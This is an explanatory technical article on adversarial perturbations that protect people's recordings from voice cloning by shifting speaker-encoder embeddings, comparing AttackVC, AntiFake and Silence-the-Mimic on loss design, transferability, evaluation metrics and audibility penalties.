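# Adversarial perturbations that target speaker encoders to block voice cloning

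## How voice cloning copies a speaker, and where a protective perturbation acts

Voice cloning produces artificial speech in a particular person's voice. The cloning system, called a synthesizer, needs a clip of that person's speech to imitate, called the reference recording. A text-to-speech synthesizer reads out any sentence the user types, while a voice-conversion synthesizer changes the voice in another person's speech but keeps the words. Both kinds can now do zero-shot cloning, which means imitating a speaker who was not in the training data, using one short clip and no further training.

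The reference clip can be very short, and most people who have ever posted a video have published enough speech for cloning. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model with openly released weights that works from as little as three seconds of reference audio. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source cloning models and found that the clones grew more like the real speaker until the reference reached roughly 8 to 12 seconds, with little gain after that.

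A protective perturbation is a small computed change that a speaker, or a platform acting for them, adds to a recording before publishing it. People should still hear the same voice, but a synthesizer that copies from the recording should produce a different one. Deepfake detection instead looks for traces of synthesis in an existing clip, and watermarking hides an identifier in the audio so that someone can trace it later. The best-known perturbation method is AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023). *AntiFake* gives several reasons for wanting prevention as well as detection, including a 2019 fraud in which a caller used a synthetic voice to pose as a chief executive's boss and stole $243,000.

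### From the reference recording to the clone

A protective perturbation exploits one step in the cloning process, so it helps to follow a recording all the way through. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Google that serves as a good example. The system is old, but its parts are cleanly separated and many later systems share its layout.

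Synthesizers usually begin by resampling the audio to a fixed number of samples per second, evening out the volume and trimming the silence. Then they convert the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records the energy in each frequency band at each moment. "Mel" means that the bands follow human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Jia and colleagues use 40 bands at this stage.

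Next, the speaker encoder, a network, turns the recording into a vector describing who is speaking. The system cuts the spectrogram into 800-millisecond windows, each overlapping the previous one by half, so a five-second clip gives about eleven windows. For each window, the encoder outputs 256 numbers, called a partial embedding. The system averages the partial embeddings and rescales the result to length one to get the final speaker embedding. Averaging makes the embedding steadier by reducing the effect of an odd vowel or a cough in one window. It also reduces the effect of a perturbation that works on only a few windows, which makes the speaker's voice harder to protect.

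Two more networks generate the speech. The first converts the text into phonemes, attaches the speaker embedding to its representation of the text at every time step, and predicts a mel-spectrogram of the new sentence. The second, the vocoder, turns that spectrogram into a waveform without receiving the embedding. In this design, all information from the reference recording therefore passes through the embedding's 256 numbers. If the embedding matches a different speaker, the system still reads the sentence fluently, but in the wrong voice.

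Voice conversion has the same bottleneck. In the designs that Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, worked with, one encoder extracts the words from the source speech, a speaker encoder extracts the voice from the reference, and a decoder combines the two. (Some newer synthesizers have no explicit speaker encoder and read the reference audio or its tokens directly. Whether the same trick works on them is a separate matter.)

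### How a speaker encoder separates voices

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 256. Clip A has the embedding (3, 4) and clip B has (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. The vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the clips probably come from the same speaker. Clip C has the embedding (4, −3). Its dot product with A is 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0 and C presumably comes from someone else. Doubling A to (6, 8) would not change either similarity, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

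Nobody writes down what the numbers should mean. Training settles that. Jia and colleagues use a method from Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, which works on batches of 64 speakers with ten clips each. The encoder computes an embedding for every clip, and the training procedure averages each speaker's embeddings into a centroid. It then scores every clip against every centroid. For clip i of speaker j and the centroid of speaker k, the score is

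S(ji, k) = w · cos(e_ji, c_k) + b

where w and b are two numbers that the training also adjusts. The loss for the clip, in the version that Wan and colleagues found slightly better for free speech, is

L(e_ji) = −S(ji, j) + log Σ_k exp S(ji, k)

This loss is small when the clip lies close to its own speaker's centroid and far from the other 63. When scoring a clip, the procedure leaves it out of its own speaker's centroid, since a clip is trivially similar to an average that contains it. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss over about 36 million utterances from 18,000 speakers. By the end of training, clips of one person cluster together even when that person was not among the 18,000, which makes zero-shot cloning possible.

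The encoder's training loss rewards separating the speakers in real recordings, including noisy ones. It does not constrain where the encoder places a recording that contains a faint artificial pattern no voice or room would produce.

### Why a faint change can move an embedding a long way

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of input an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example for a classifier as a sample altered, often only minimally, so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker chooses. In the standard image case, the picture looks the same to a person, but the model labels it differently.

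*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of how tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, w · x, adding a perturbation η changes it by w · η. When no element of η can exceed a small size ε, the output increases most with η = ε · sign(w), which raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers each input that has a negative one. Every change then increases the output, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total increase is ε·m·n.

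One second of speech at 16 kHz contains 16,000 samples. With ε = 0.001 and every weight of size 0.01, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 0.16. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect is ε·m·√n, or about 0.0013, which is about 126 times weaker. Yu, Zhai and Zhang checked this on speech and report in the notes to AntiFake's code that random noise with the same distribution as their perturbation protected recordings less well than the optimised version.

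For small changes to the input of a speaker encoder, the gradient plays the role that the weights play in a weighted sum. In ordinary training, backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. A defender freezes the weights and runs the same calculation on the input. The result is one number for every audio sample (or every cell of the spectrogram), which gives the direction to nudge it so that the embedding leaves the speaker's cluster fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single such step, η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss. On one standard image classifier, a step no larger than the smallest unit of an 8-bit pixel was enough to change the label assigned to an image.

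The weighted-sum explanation is probably too simple for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found a lot of non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, and more of it along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Gradient-guided changes still fool networks, whatever the reason. But the non-linearity is a decent reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, as the methods for protecting speech do.

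Adversarial examples have mostly been used against systems that people want to keep working. NIST, for example, describes a waveform almost identical to the original that a speech recogniser transcribes as any text the attacker chooses. Huang and colleagues instead had speakers use adversarial examples to protect their own voices from cloning, in what they describe as the first known adversarial attack on voice conversion. They tried targeting the synthesizer's final output and the speaker embedding. Targeting the embedding was more efficient, because it requires only the encoder, and it worked well on both models they tested.

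### What the cloner and the defender each have

The protection makes sense only under certain assumptions about what the cloner and the defender can access. Yu and colleagues assume a cloner who has never recorded the victim directly and has to collect clips from social media, websites and video platforms. This cloner has moderate computing power and either runs a good existing synthesizer or trains one on public speech data. The defender can only edit recordings before they go online, and doesn't know which synthesizer the cloner will use and cannot send it test queries.

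That last assumption is harsh, and not everyone adopts it. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes the defender has full knowledge of the cloner's model, including its structure and gradients. Researchers call this the white-box case. In the black-box case, the defender lacks access to the synthesizer's encoder. A white-box result shows what the perturbation can do when the defender has perfect information, which no real speaker posting a video will have. In the black-box case, the defender computes the perturbation on a surrogate encoder, one they can run and differentiate, and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works on the synthesizer they never saw. Although *De-AntiFake* gives the defender full knowledge, it assumes the cloner doesn't know the protection method. The cloner may still hear something odd in the recording, or get a disappointing clone, and clean up the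 audio before trying again.

The defender wants three conditions to hold. In these conditions, x is the original recording, δ is the perturbation, and G(t, x) is the clone that a synthesizer makes from text t and reference x. H is the speaker a human listener hears, and SV is the speaker verification software's decision to accept or reject a clip as coming from an enrolled speaker.

1. H(x + δ) ≈ H(x). People hear the same speaker in the protected recording.
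2. H(G(t, x + δ)) ≠ H(G(t, x)). People hear someone else in the clone.
3. SV(G(t, x + δ)) ≠ SV(G(t, x)). The software rejects the clone.

The defender needs all three, but according to Fan and colleagues, the cloner needs to defeat only the second or the third, depending on whether they want to fool a relative or a bank's phone line. Yu and colleagues also want the clone to sound like another person, not like silence or whistling, because an obviously broken result would alert the cloner.

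A defender can't optimise any of these conditions directly, because no gradient can be computed through a human listener and the defender doesn't have the cloner's synthesizer. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026), which proposes a faster way to compute perturbations, uses the same substitute as earlier work. It shifts the output of a speaker encoder and relies on the clone's voice changing as a result. The conditions then serve as a test of the finished perturbation.

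### How software and listeners judge the result

A verification system typically computes embeddings of a new clip and a genuine one, and accepts the new clip if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances, in which an impostor gets in, but increases false rejections, in which the real speaker is turned away. At some threshold the two error rates are equal, and their shared value is called the equal error rate. Papers on voice protection commonly use that threshold.

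Huang and colleagues set their threshold using VCTK, a collection of English speech from 109 speakers. They scored half of their sampled clips against other clips of the same person and half against clips of different people. At a threshold of 0.683, the two error rates were equal, with 5.6% of same-speaker pairs rejected and 5.6% of different-speaker pairs accepted. The threshold depends on the verifier and the data. Xu, also using VCTK, arrived at thresholds of 0.7318, 0.6466 and 0.7507 for the verifiers ECAPA-TDNN, pyannote.audio and TitaNet, respectively. Verifiers can also give very different results on the same clones. When the synthesizer GPT-SoVITS cloned voices from recordings protected with Xu's method, TitaNet rejected 96.0% of the clones and pyannote.audio rejected 68.8%. A protection rate, the share of clones that a verifier rejects once the reference is protected, is therefore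 hard to interpret unless the verifier is known.

It also depends on which clones the researchers count. Huang and colleagues kept only conversions that their verifier had accepted before any protection, reasonably enough, since a failed clone needs no defence. Yet for AUTOVC, one of their two synthesizers, only about 27% of listeners' votes on those clones were for "same speaker". Yu and colleagues found that the few protected clones one of their verifiers still accepted sounded very unlike the victim to listeners, who rated them 4.76 out of 5 for dissimilarity. Verifiers and listeners disagree often enough that the second and third conditions need separate tests.

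For the sound of the protected recording itself, papers mostly report three measures:

- MOS, the mean opinion score, is a rating of audio quality from 1 to 5. Jia and colleagues collected theirs from human raters. Most papers on protection use a network called NISQA, which predicts the score from the audio alone.
- PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares the altered recording with the original and estimates how much worse it sounds, on a scale from about 1 to 4.5.
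- STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) also compares the two recordings, and estimates from 0 to 1 how well a listener could still make out the words.

Yu and colleagues treat a predicted MOS of 3 or more as fairly good, and the unmodified recordings in TIMIT, a standard speech collection, average only 3.45. A protected clip that scores 3.4 may or may not be damaged. In Xu's tests against GPT-SoVITS, AntiFake's official setting and Xu's own method had nearly the same predicted MOS (3.25 and 3.26), but AntiFake scored lower on PESQ (2.00 against 2.54) and STOI (0.82 against 0.91). NISQA predicts MOS without using the original recording, so its score doesn't measure how much the protected clip differs from the original.

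All three measures are about quality or clarity. A clip could score well on MOS and still sound like a different person, so testing the first condition calls for listeners. Huang and colleagues asked listeners to compare protected clips with the originals. After they trimmed the most extreme votes for each pair, at least 70% of the remaining votes were "same speaker, absolutely sure" for one synthesizer's perturbations and at least 85% for the other's.

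## How the perturbation moves the speaker embedding

A defender who can run gradients back through a synthesizer can use them to change either the cloned speech or the speaker embedding. The clone is the more direct target, since it is what the defender wants to spoil. Huang and colleagues compared the two in the method that later papers call AttackVC, and favored the embedding. AntiFake also targets the embedding but changes most of the rest of the method.

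### What AttackVC attacked

AttackVC comes in three versions, which act on different parts of a voice-conversion model:

- The end-to-end attack runs the whole model and changes the output spectrogram.
- The embedding attack runs only the speaker encoder and changes the embedding.
- The feedback attack runs the whole model, passes the output spectrogram back through the speaker encoder, and changes the embedding of the clone.

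All three minimise a loss of the same form. For the embedding attack it is

‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖ − λ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

where E is the speaker encoder, x is the recording, δ is the perturbation and y is a clip of someone else. The first term pulls the embedding towards the other speaker, and the second pushes it away from the real one. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the pull counts ten times as much as the push. In their tests, y always came from a speaker of the opposite gender.

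They also had to keep the perturbation from growing too large, so they wrote it as δ = ε · tanh(w) and optimised w, instead of trimming the perturbation after every step. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so w = 1 gives a change of 0.76ε, w = 3 gives 0.995ε, and no value of w gives a change larger than ε. The optimisation starts from random values of w and takes 1,500 steps.

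The table gives the pass rate when the defender had full access to the model. The pass rate is the share of clones that the verifier still accepted as the real speaker. Without protection, every pass rate would be 100%, because Huang and colleagues tested only clones that their verifier had already accepted. "Chou's model" is a voice-conversion system by Chou and colleagues.

| Attack | Chou's model | AUTOVC |
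|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 45% | 58% |
| Embedding | 48% | 34% |
| Feedback | 40% | 59% |

Each figure comes from 100 recordings, so the differences on Chou's model could easily be due to chance, but the gap on AUTOVC probably isn't. The protected recordings themselves still passed as the real speaker at least 94% of the time under every attack.

It is slightly surprising that the feedback attack did far worse than the embedding attack on AUTOVC, because the feedback attack optimises something much closer to the defender's goal, whose voice the clone has. The embedding attack is also faster, and it is the default in the released script, *attack.py*. It is the only attack in the script that doesn't require a clip of source speech, so the defender never has to guess what the cloner will make the voice say.

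### Why AttackVC's perturbations fit one model

An encoder-only attack still targets one particular encoder. The encoder in Chou's model takes a spectrogram with 512 bands and outputs 128 numbers, while AUTOVC's takes 80 bands and outputs 256. Each encoder learned its own arrangement of voices, so a change that moves a recording out of the speaker's cluster in one may leave it inside the cluster in the other.

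Yu and colleagues later found evidence that these two types of encoder respond to different features of the sound. They took perturbations computed against each encoder, shuffled them in time to make noise of the same size, and compared how the real and shuffled versions changed various summaries of the recording. The biggest difference for the encoder from Chou's model was in a summary that spaces its frequency bands the way human hearing does, while for an encoder trained with the loss of Wan and colleagues, as AUTOVC's was, it was in a summary with evenly spaced bands. No summary they tried stood out for every encoder.

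AttackVC also depends on the model because it alters the model's mel-spectrogram rather than the waveform. A vocoder has to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound, so the speaker posts a resynthesis of the whole recording. Huang and colleagues used one vocoder for Chou's model and another for AUTOVC.

Huang and colleagues ran an easy black-box test, using substitute models that resembled the targets. For Chou's model, they trained a second copy with the same architecture from a different random start. For AUTOVC, they trained a new speaker encoder with a similar architecture. They computed perturbations on these substitutes and tried them on the public models. Listeners then compared the clones with the real speaker. The share of votes for "different, absolutely sure" fell from about 58% in the white-box test to 41% in the black-box test for Chou's model, and from about 68% to 54% for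 AUTOVC. The AUTOVC figures mean less, since most listeners had already heard a different speaker in its unprotected clones. The results suggest that some protection survives a change in the encoder's starting weights, but they are weak evidence about an encoder with a different design and different training data.

The defender also cannot make up for a poor match by increasing the perturbation, because in the black-box tests on Chou's model, the verifier stopped recognising the speaker in many of the protected recordings once ε reached 0.1. That is the default setting in *attack.py*, although the paper's own tests on that model used 0.075.

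Liu, Zhang and Miao (2023), in *Protecting Your Voice from Speech Synthesis Attacks*, retested AttackVC as a baseline for their own method, which alters selected frequency bands. They measured distortion as one minus the cosine similarity between the protected clip and the original, and allowed about 0.12, which is roughly how far a speaker's ordinary clips lie from that speaker's average embedding. At this level, AttackVC reduced the pass rate from 84.1% to 46.3% on Chou's model and from 52.4% to 29.3% on AUTOVC. Both are relative drops of about 45%, somewhat smaller than Huang and colleagues reported. Liu and colleagues had an interest in favoring their own method, but they did test AttackVC on the models it was designed for. When they tried it on SV2TTS, a text-to-speech system with the layout Jia and colleagues described, they found the protected recordings "beyond human perception",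 which presumably means too distorted to use.

Yu and colleagues object to AttackVC mainly because a speaker can't know which model a cloner will use. They add that newer synthesizers have different architectures and ordinary users can't be expected to tune settings like ε by hand. AntiFake is their attempt to fix these problems. Like AttackVC's embedding attack, it targets the speaker encoder, but it computes the gradient against several encoders at once and adds the perturbation directly to the waveform.

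### AntiFake's objective and the threshold loss

In its general form, AntiFake looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α · M(δ)

Here g is the speaker encoder, D is the distance between two embeddings, M measures how audible the perturbation is, and α sets how much audibility counts. The first part moves the embedding away from the speaker, and the second keeps the recording pleasant enough to publish.

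As written, the formula doesn't limit how far the embedding moves, so the optimisation will keep pushing it for as long as the extra distance outweighs the extra noise. Yu and colleagues warn that the embedding can then reach abnormally high values, which lead to the silence or whistling that would alert the cloner. This makes sense because the network that generates the speech is trained on embeddings of real voices, and there's no reason to expect sensible speech from a vector far from all of them.

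A distance threshold T is one way to limit the push. The loss, which the optimisation now tries to make as small as possible, becomes

L = ELU(T − D)

where ELU, the exponential linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns a negative number z into a(eᶻ − 1). The constant a sets how much credit the perturbation gets for going past the threshold.

Suppose T = 4. If the embedding has moved a distance of D = 3, then T − D = 1 and the loss is 1. At a distance of 5, T − D = −1 and the loss is a(e⁻¹ − 1), or about −0.63a. At 10, it is a(e⁻⁶ − 1), or about −1.0a. Moving from 5 to 10 therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.37a, and going on to 100 would lower it by almost nothing more.

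The slope of the loss, which the optimisation follows, shows the fading more directly. Below the threshold, each extra unit of distance reduces the loss by one unit. At a distance of 5 the rate is 0.37a per unit, and at 10 it is 0.0025a. AntiFake also minimises audibility, so once the embedding is well past the threshold, the easiest way to reduce the total loss is to make the perturbation quieter. A simple cut-off at T would also have kept the embedding from moving ever further away, but its slope drops to zero as soon as the distance reaches T, which would leave the embedding at the threshold with no safety margin.

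AntiFake derives the threshold T from the distance between the embeddings of the user's voice and another speaker's clip, rather than using an arbitrary number. The perturbation then has to move the user's embedding about that far, in whatever direction is easiest. Yu and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds from 3 to 9, and found that higher thresholds gave better protection but much worse audio quality.

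Yu and colleagues describe AntiFake's distance in words as the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding elements of the two embeddings. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives 1 + 1 = 2. Unlike cosine similarity, which verification systems typically use, this distance is sensitive to the vectors' lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 7 apart. An encoder that doesn't rescale its output to length one can therefore produce a large distance partly by producing large numbers, which may explain the abnormally high values.

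The printed formula is slightly different from the description. It arranges the embedding as a grid of n rows and m columns, adds up the differences within each row, and only then takes absolute values:

d(e₁, e₂) = Σᵢ | Σⱼ (e₁,ᵢⱼ − e₂,ᵢⱼ) |

If a row contains the differences +0.3 and −0.3, the formula gives 0, while the description in words gives 0.6. The two agree when the embedding is a single column of numbers, as most speaker embeddings are. Yu and colleagues don't say in the notes accompanying their code which version it computes. The version in words is more likely to be intended, because if opposite changes could cancel, the distance would miss some of the movement it is supposed to measure.

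### Aiming at another speaker

AntiFake's other scheme replaces the threshold with a destination. It picks a clip x_T from a different speaker and minimises

L = D(g(x + δ), g(x_T))

The loss is lowest when the protected recording has the same embedding as the other speaker's clip. This removes the danger of overshooting, because the target embedding comes from a real voice, which a synthesizer should be able to reproduce. Yu and colleagues use the target to steer the embedding towards that of a natural voice, and they don't need the clone to sound like the target speaker in particular.

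A target embedding gives the optimisation fewer options than a distance threshold does. Many embeddings in a space with hundreds of dimensions are far enough from the original to meet a threshold, but a target is a single point. If the encoder makes that point hard to reach from a particular recording, the optimisation may get stuck or need a louder perturbation.

The choice of target therefore matters, and AntiFake involves the user in it. The program randomly draws five sentences, each by a different speaker, from a public speech collection such as VCTK and ranks them by how far their embeddings lie from the user's. The user listens to each one and rates from 1 to 5 how different the speaker sounds from their own voice. AntiFake includes these ratings because a voice that an encoder places far from the user's may still sound rather similar to a human.

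When the two rankings conflict, AntiFake combines them with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a general method for making decisions with several criteria. For each criterion, the method compares the candidates in pairs, rates how much better one is than the other, and converts these ratings into priorities that add up to one. It then takes a weighted average of each candidate's priorities across the criteria.

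As a simplified example, suppose three candidate voices have embedding distances of 6, 5 and 4 from the user, and the user rates their dissimilarity as 2, 5 and 3. If the pairwise comparisons are the ratios of these numbers, the priorities are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 for distance, and 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for the user's ratings. Weighting both criteria equally gives totals of about 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28. The second candidate wins clearly, even though the first is further from the user in the encoder's embedding space.

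AntiFake clones the voice from the finished recording and plays the result to the user. If the clone still sounds too much like them, they can continue the optimisation or restart it with adjusted settings. Of the 24 people who tried the system for Yu and colleagues, four wanted less involvement and suggested something like a one-click version.

Xu's Silence-the-Mimic chooses a target voice without a listening test. It takes one clip from each of 100 VCTK speakers and picks the voice whose embedding is fifth-farthest from the original, possibly to avoid the most extreme outliers. Its loss adds the sum of absolute differences between the protected and target embeddings to one minus their cosine similarity, which pushes the protected embedding to match the target's individual values and direction.

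A target may also help someone who publishes many recordings. A cloner with twenty clips of the same person can average their embeddings. If each clip's embedding had moved in a different direction, some of the shifts would cancel, and the average could be closer to the real voice than any single clip. Yu and colleagues suggest using the same target for all of a person's recordings, so that every embedding moves toward the same wrong speaker. They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, but the reasoning seems sound, and the threshold scheme has no obvious equivalent.

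### Making every segment move

Both schemes still have to deal with synthesizers that average partial embeddings from many segments of the recording. Yu and colleagues first optimised the distance of the combined embedding directly, but found that the optimisation tended to get stuck. The embeddings of some segments moved a long way early on, which improved the average even though others barely moved. The average was then hard to improve further.

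AntiFake therefore measures each segment separately and gives the most weight to the segments that have moved the least. If dᵢ is the distance that segment i has moved from its original embedding and K is the number of segments, the weight is

Wᵢ = (1/(dᵢ + ε)) / Σₖ (1/(dₖ + ε))

where the sum runs over all K segments. In this formula, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and has nothing to do with the limit on the perturbation's size. It matters at the very start, when no segment has moved and every weight comes out as 1/K.

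If a recording has three segments that have moved 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the inverses, ignoring ε, are 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 8. The weights are therefore 5/8 = 0.625, 2/8 = 0.25 and 1/8 = 0.125. If these weights stay fixed during an optimisation step, an extra unit of movement in the segment that has moved least counts five times as much as one in the segment that has moved most.

In the threshold scheme, the weights also help prevent a recording from reaching the threshold while one stretch of speech is almost unchanged. A defender would want this because a cloner might use only that stretch. The weighted distance in the example is 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.375, well below the ordinary average of 0.57. This weighted sum is the harmonic mean of the distances, which can never exceed the smallest distance multiplied by the number of segments. If one segment out of ten has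 moved by only 0.1, the total stays below 1 however far the other nine move, so the recording can't reach a threshold of 4.

The weighting suits the target scheme less well, because the loss measures each segment's distance to the target while the weights still depend on how far the segment has moved from the original. A segment that has moved far in the wrong direction gets a low weight, even though it is still far from the target.

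In each iteration, AntiFake adds the current perturbation to the recording, computes the partial embeddings, and updates the segment weights. It then calculates the identity loss for each encoder, combines these losses with the audibility terms, and backpropagates the total to every sample of the waveform. Finally, it adjusts the perturbation. Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations per recording.

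### Whether the target helps

In Yu and colleagues' own comparison, the two schemes perform almost identically. The protection rates count only clones that had fooled the verifier before protection. For dissimilarity, listeners rated how different the clone's speaker sounded from the victim on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Threshold | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Protection rate, GMM-UBM | 98.50% | 98.50% |
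| Protection rate, ivector-PLDA | 98.75% | 99.50% |
| Protection rate, Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |
| Dissimilarity | 4.85 | 4.88 |
| Predicted MOS of the protected recording | 3.44 | 3.32 |

Yu and colleagues think the threshold scheme's quality may be 0.12 higher because the scheme has greater freedom. That could be right, but the difference is small next to the spread between recordings, which is about 0.6 for both schemes. The protection rates don't show which scheme is better either, because both are close to the maximum. Four of the five synthesizers in the test used encoders that AntiFake had optimised against, so both schemes were likely to do well.

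Yu and colleagues checked the clones made from target-protected recordings and found that none sounded like the victim, but only 13.6% sounded like the target. They give two reasons for the low match with the target. First, the boundaries between speakers differ between encoders, so a recording that matches the target in one encoder may match a third person in another. Second, they say they designed the optimisation to favour leaving the original voice over reaching the target. The printed target loss contains no such preference, so if it exists, it must come from elsewhere, such as the segment weights.

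Gender transferred much better. When the target and victim differed in gender, 82.4% of the clones took on the target's gender. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that encoders represent individual voices differently but largely use the same acoustic features to distinguish male from female speech, so a perturbation that changes those features for one encoder changes them for others too.

Together, the two figures suggest that the target influences the rough direction in which the embedding moves more than where it ends up. They also suggest choosing a target of the opposite gender, as Huang and colleagues had already done. People find it easier to tell two speakers apart when their genders differ, so a clone that has switched gender is less likely to fool a relative on the phone. AntiFake's selection procedure doesn't require this, but users who rate voices by how different they sound will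 probably choose a target of the opposite gender often enough.

Xu (2026) tested the target more directly by removing it. Silence-the-Mimic then no longer pulls the embedding towards another speaker and only pushes it away from the original. The table gives the figure with the target before each arrow and the figure without it after.

| Synthesizer | Predicted MOS of the protected recording | Clones rejected by TitaNet | Clones rejected by pyannote.audio |
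|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 3.26 → 2.68 | 96.0% → 97.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| FreeVC | 3.80 → 3.38 | 98.4% → 99.8% | 94.4% → 97.4% |
| QuickVC | 3.64 → 3.42 | 99.6% → 99.4% | 98.8% → 97.4% |
| TriAAN-VC | 2.86 → 2.84 | 67.8% → 51.6% | 43.4% → 20.4% |

On the first three synthesizers, removing the target made the protected recordings sound worse but hardly affected the protection. PESQ also fell to 2.22 on all three. On TriAAN-VC, the predicted quality stayed about the same, but the protection collapsed. Unusually, TriAAN-VC's speaker embedding varies in length with the recording. This may contribute to the difference, but Xu didn't test that.

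Xu's untargeted version has no threshold, so this result need not count against the threshold scheme or contradict Yu and colleagues, who found slightly better quality without a target. Xu's version is much closer to the unlimited push that AntiFake's threshold was designed to prevent. Silence-the-Mimic caps how much each part of the spectrogram can change, but within those caps, moving the embedding farther always improves an untargeted loss, so the optimisation is likely to use the whole allowance. With a target, the loss stops falling once the embedding reaches it. A threshold might recover much of the lost quality in the same way, but nobody has tested this under Xu's conditions.

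The evidence so far mildly favours moving the embedding toward a target. This reduces protection little or not at all, gives better quality than pushing the embedding away without limit, and gives the defender some influence over the gender of the cloned voice. AntiFake's released code uses a target by default and offers the threshold as an option.

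## How the protected recording is kept natural

Enough noise will push almost any recording's embedding out of its speaker's cluster, but it is harder to do this and keep the recording good enough to post. To do both, the defender needs an estimate of what people will hear, in a form that an optimiser can use.

### Why a limit on size does not track hearing

The simplest estimate of how audible a perturbation will be is its size, usually measured with an Lp norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one sample, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a perturbation of two samples, (0.003, −0.004), the L∞ norm is 0.004 and the L2 norm is 0.005. Both are easy to compute, but they don't account for the frequency of the added sound or the other sounds present at the same time, which both strongly affect what people hear.

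Li, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Voice Guard*, use this approximation for the quietest tone a person can hear in silence, in decibels, with the frequency f in kilohertz:

A(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 exp(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula puts the threshold of hearing at 23 dB for a 100 Hz tone and −5 dB for a 3,300 Hz tone. This 28 dB gap is a factor of about 25 in amplitude, so a low hum can have about 25 times the amplitude of a whistle when both are barely audible. Any Lp norm would also be about 25 times as large for the hum. For sounds above the threshold, researchers use equal-loudness contours, which are curves joining tones of different frequencies that people judge equally loud. Where a contour is higher, a tone needs more sound pressure to seem as loud.

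Masking is the other effect that Lp norms don't account for. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in frequency and time, so a faint hiss that is obvious during a pause may disappear under a vowel. Yu and colleagues found that perturbations optimised with Lp norms remained audible, and included a term for each effect in AntiFake.

### AntiFake's penalty and its misprint

The term for frequency is a weighted sum over frequency bands:

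L_percept(δ) = Σₖ W(fₖ) · |δ(fₖ)|

Here δ(fₖ) is the strength of the perturbation in band k, and W(fₖ) sets how much that band counts. AntiFake derives the weights from an equal-loudness contour, scaled linearly so that −20 dB gives a weight of 1 and 80 dB gives a weight of 0. A band where the contour is at 0 dB has a weight of 0.8, while one where it is at 70 dB has a weight of 0.1, so the same amount of perturbation counts only an eighth as much in the second band. The optimisation should therefore shift the perturbation into bands that people hear poorly.

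The next sentence of the paper contradicts the printed mapping by assigning higher weights to the bands that are harder to hear. With those weights, reducing the penalty would remove the perturbation from the bands where people would notice it least. The printed mapping is very likely the intended one. Yu and colleagues elsewhere describe the weights as inversely related to the contour's sound pressure, and only that version penalizes the hard-to-hear bands less, as they say they want to. The contradictory sentence would make sense if AntiFake multiplied the perturbation itself by W, so it may describe an earlier design.

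The penalty depends only on the perturbation, but the same perturbation is easier to hear in quiet speech than in loud speech. AntiFake therefore also includes the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is 10 log₁₀ of the ratio of the speech's power to the perturbation's power. If the speech has a thousand times the perturbation's power, the SNR is 30 dB. If the speech's power falls to a tenth of that and the perturbation stays the same, the SNR drops to 20 dB.

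Yu and colleagues chose the SNR partly because it is fast to compute, and they present it as a stand-in for masking. It is a crude stand-in because an ordinary SNR compares the total energy of the speech with that of the noise over the whole clip, so noise in a pause counts the same as equally strong noise under a vowel.

### How AntiFake's recordings sound

Clips protected by AntiFake have a predicted MOS of 3.44 with the threshold scheme and 3.32 with a target, close to the 3.45 for unmodified TIMIT speech. However, TIMIT supplied only a quarter of the speakers in the test, and Yu and colleagues don't give the predicted score of the same clips before protection, so the size of the drop is unknown.

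In a user study, 24 people protected sample recordings with AntiFake themselves. The group included 13 men and 11 women, whose education ranged from no high-school diploma to a graduate degree. In each round, they transcribed the protected clip before hearing the original, so they couldn't rely on remembering the words. All the transcriptions were correct, and the participants rated the sound quality at 3.54 out of 5 on average.

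The transcriptions are good evidence that people can follow the speech, but much weaker evidence that it sounds natural, because people can also transcribe speech heard over a bad phone line. The rating of 3.54 is hard to interpret without a rating for the unprotected clips, which Yu and colleagues don't report. They hid the purpose of the study, but admit that participants may have guessed they were judging the researchers' own tool and rated it generously.

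*CLEARMASK* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, later reported worse results for AntiFake, with a predicted MOS of 2.82 and an STOI of 0.34. An STOI that low should mean the speech is very hard to understand, which doesn't fit well with 24 people transcribing everything correctly. Differences in the recordings or settings may explain part of the gap. For example, Wang and colleagues resampled everything to 48 kHz, while AntiFake's released code expects 16 kHz. Using more encoders also tends to lower the quality.

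### Calculating what the speech will hide

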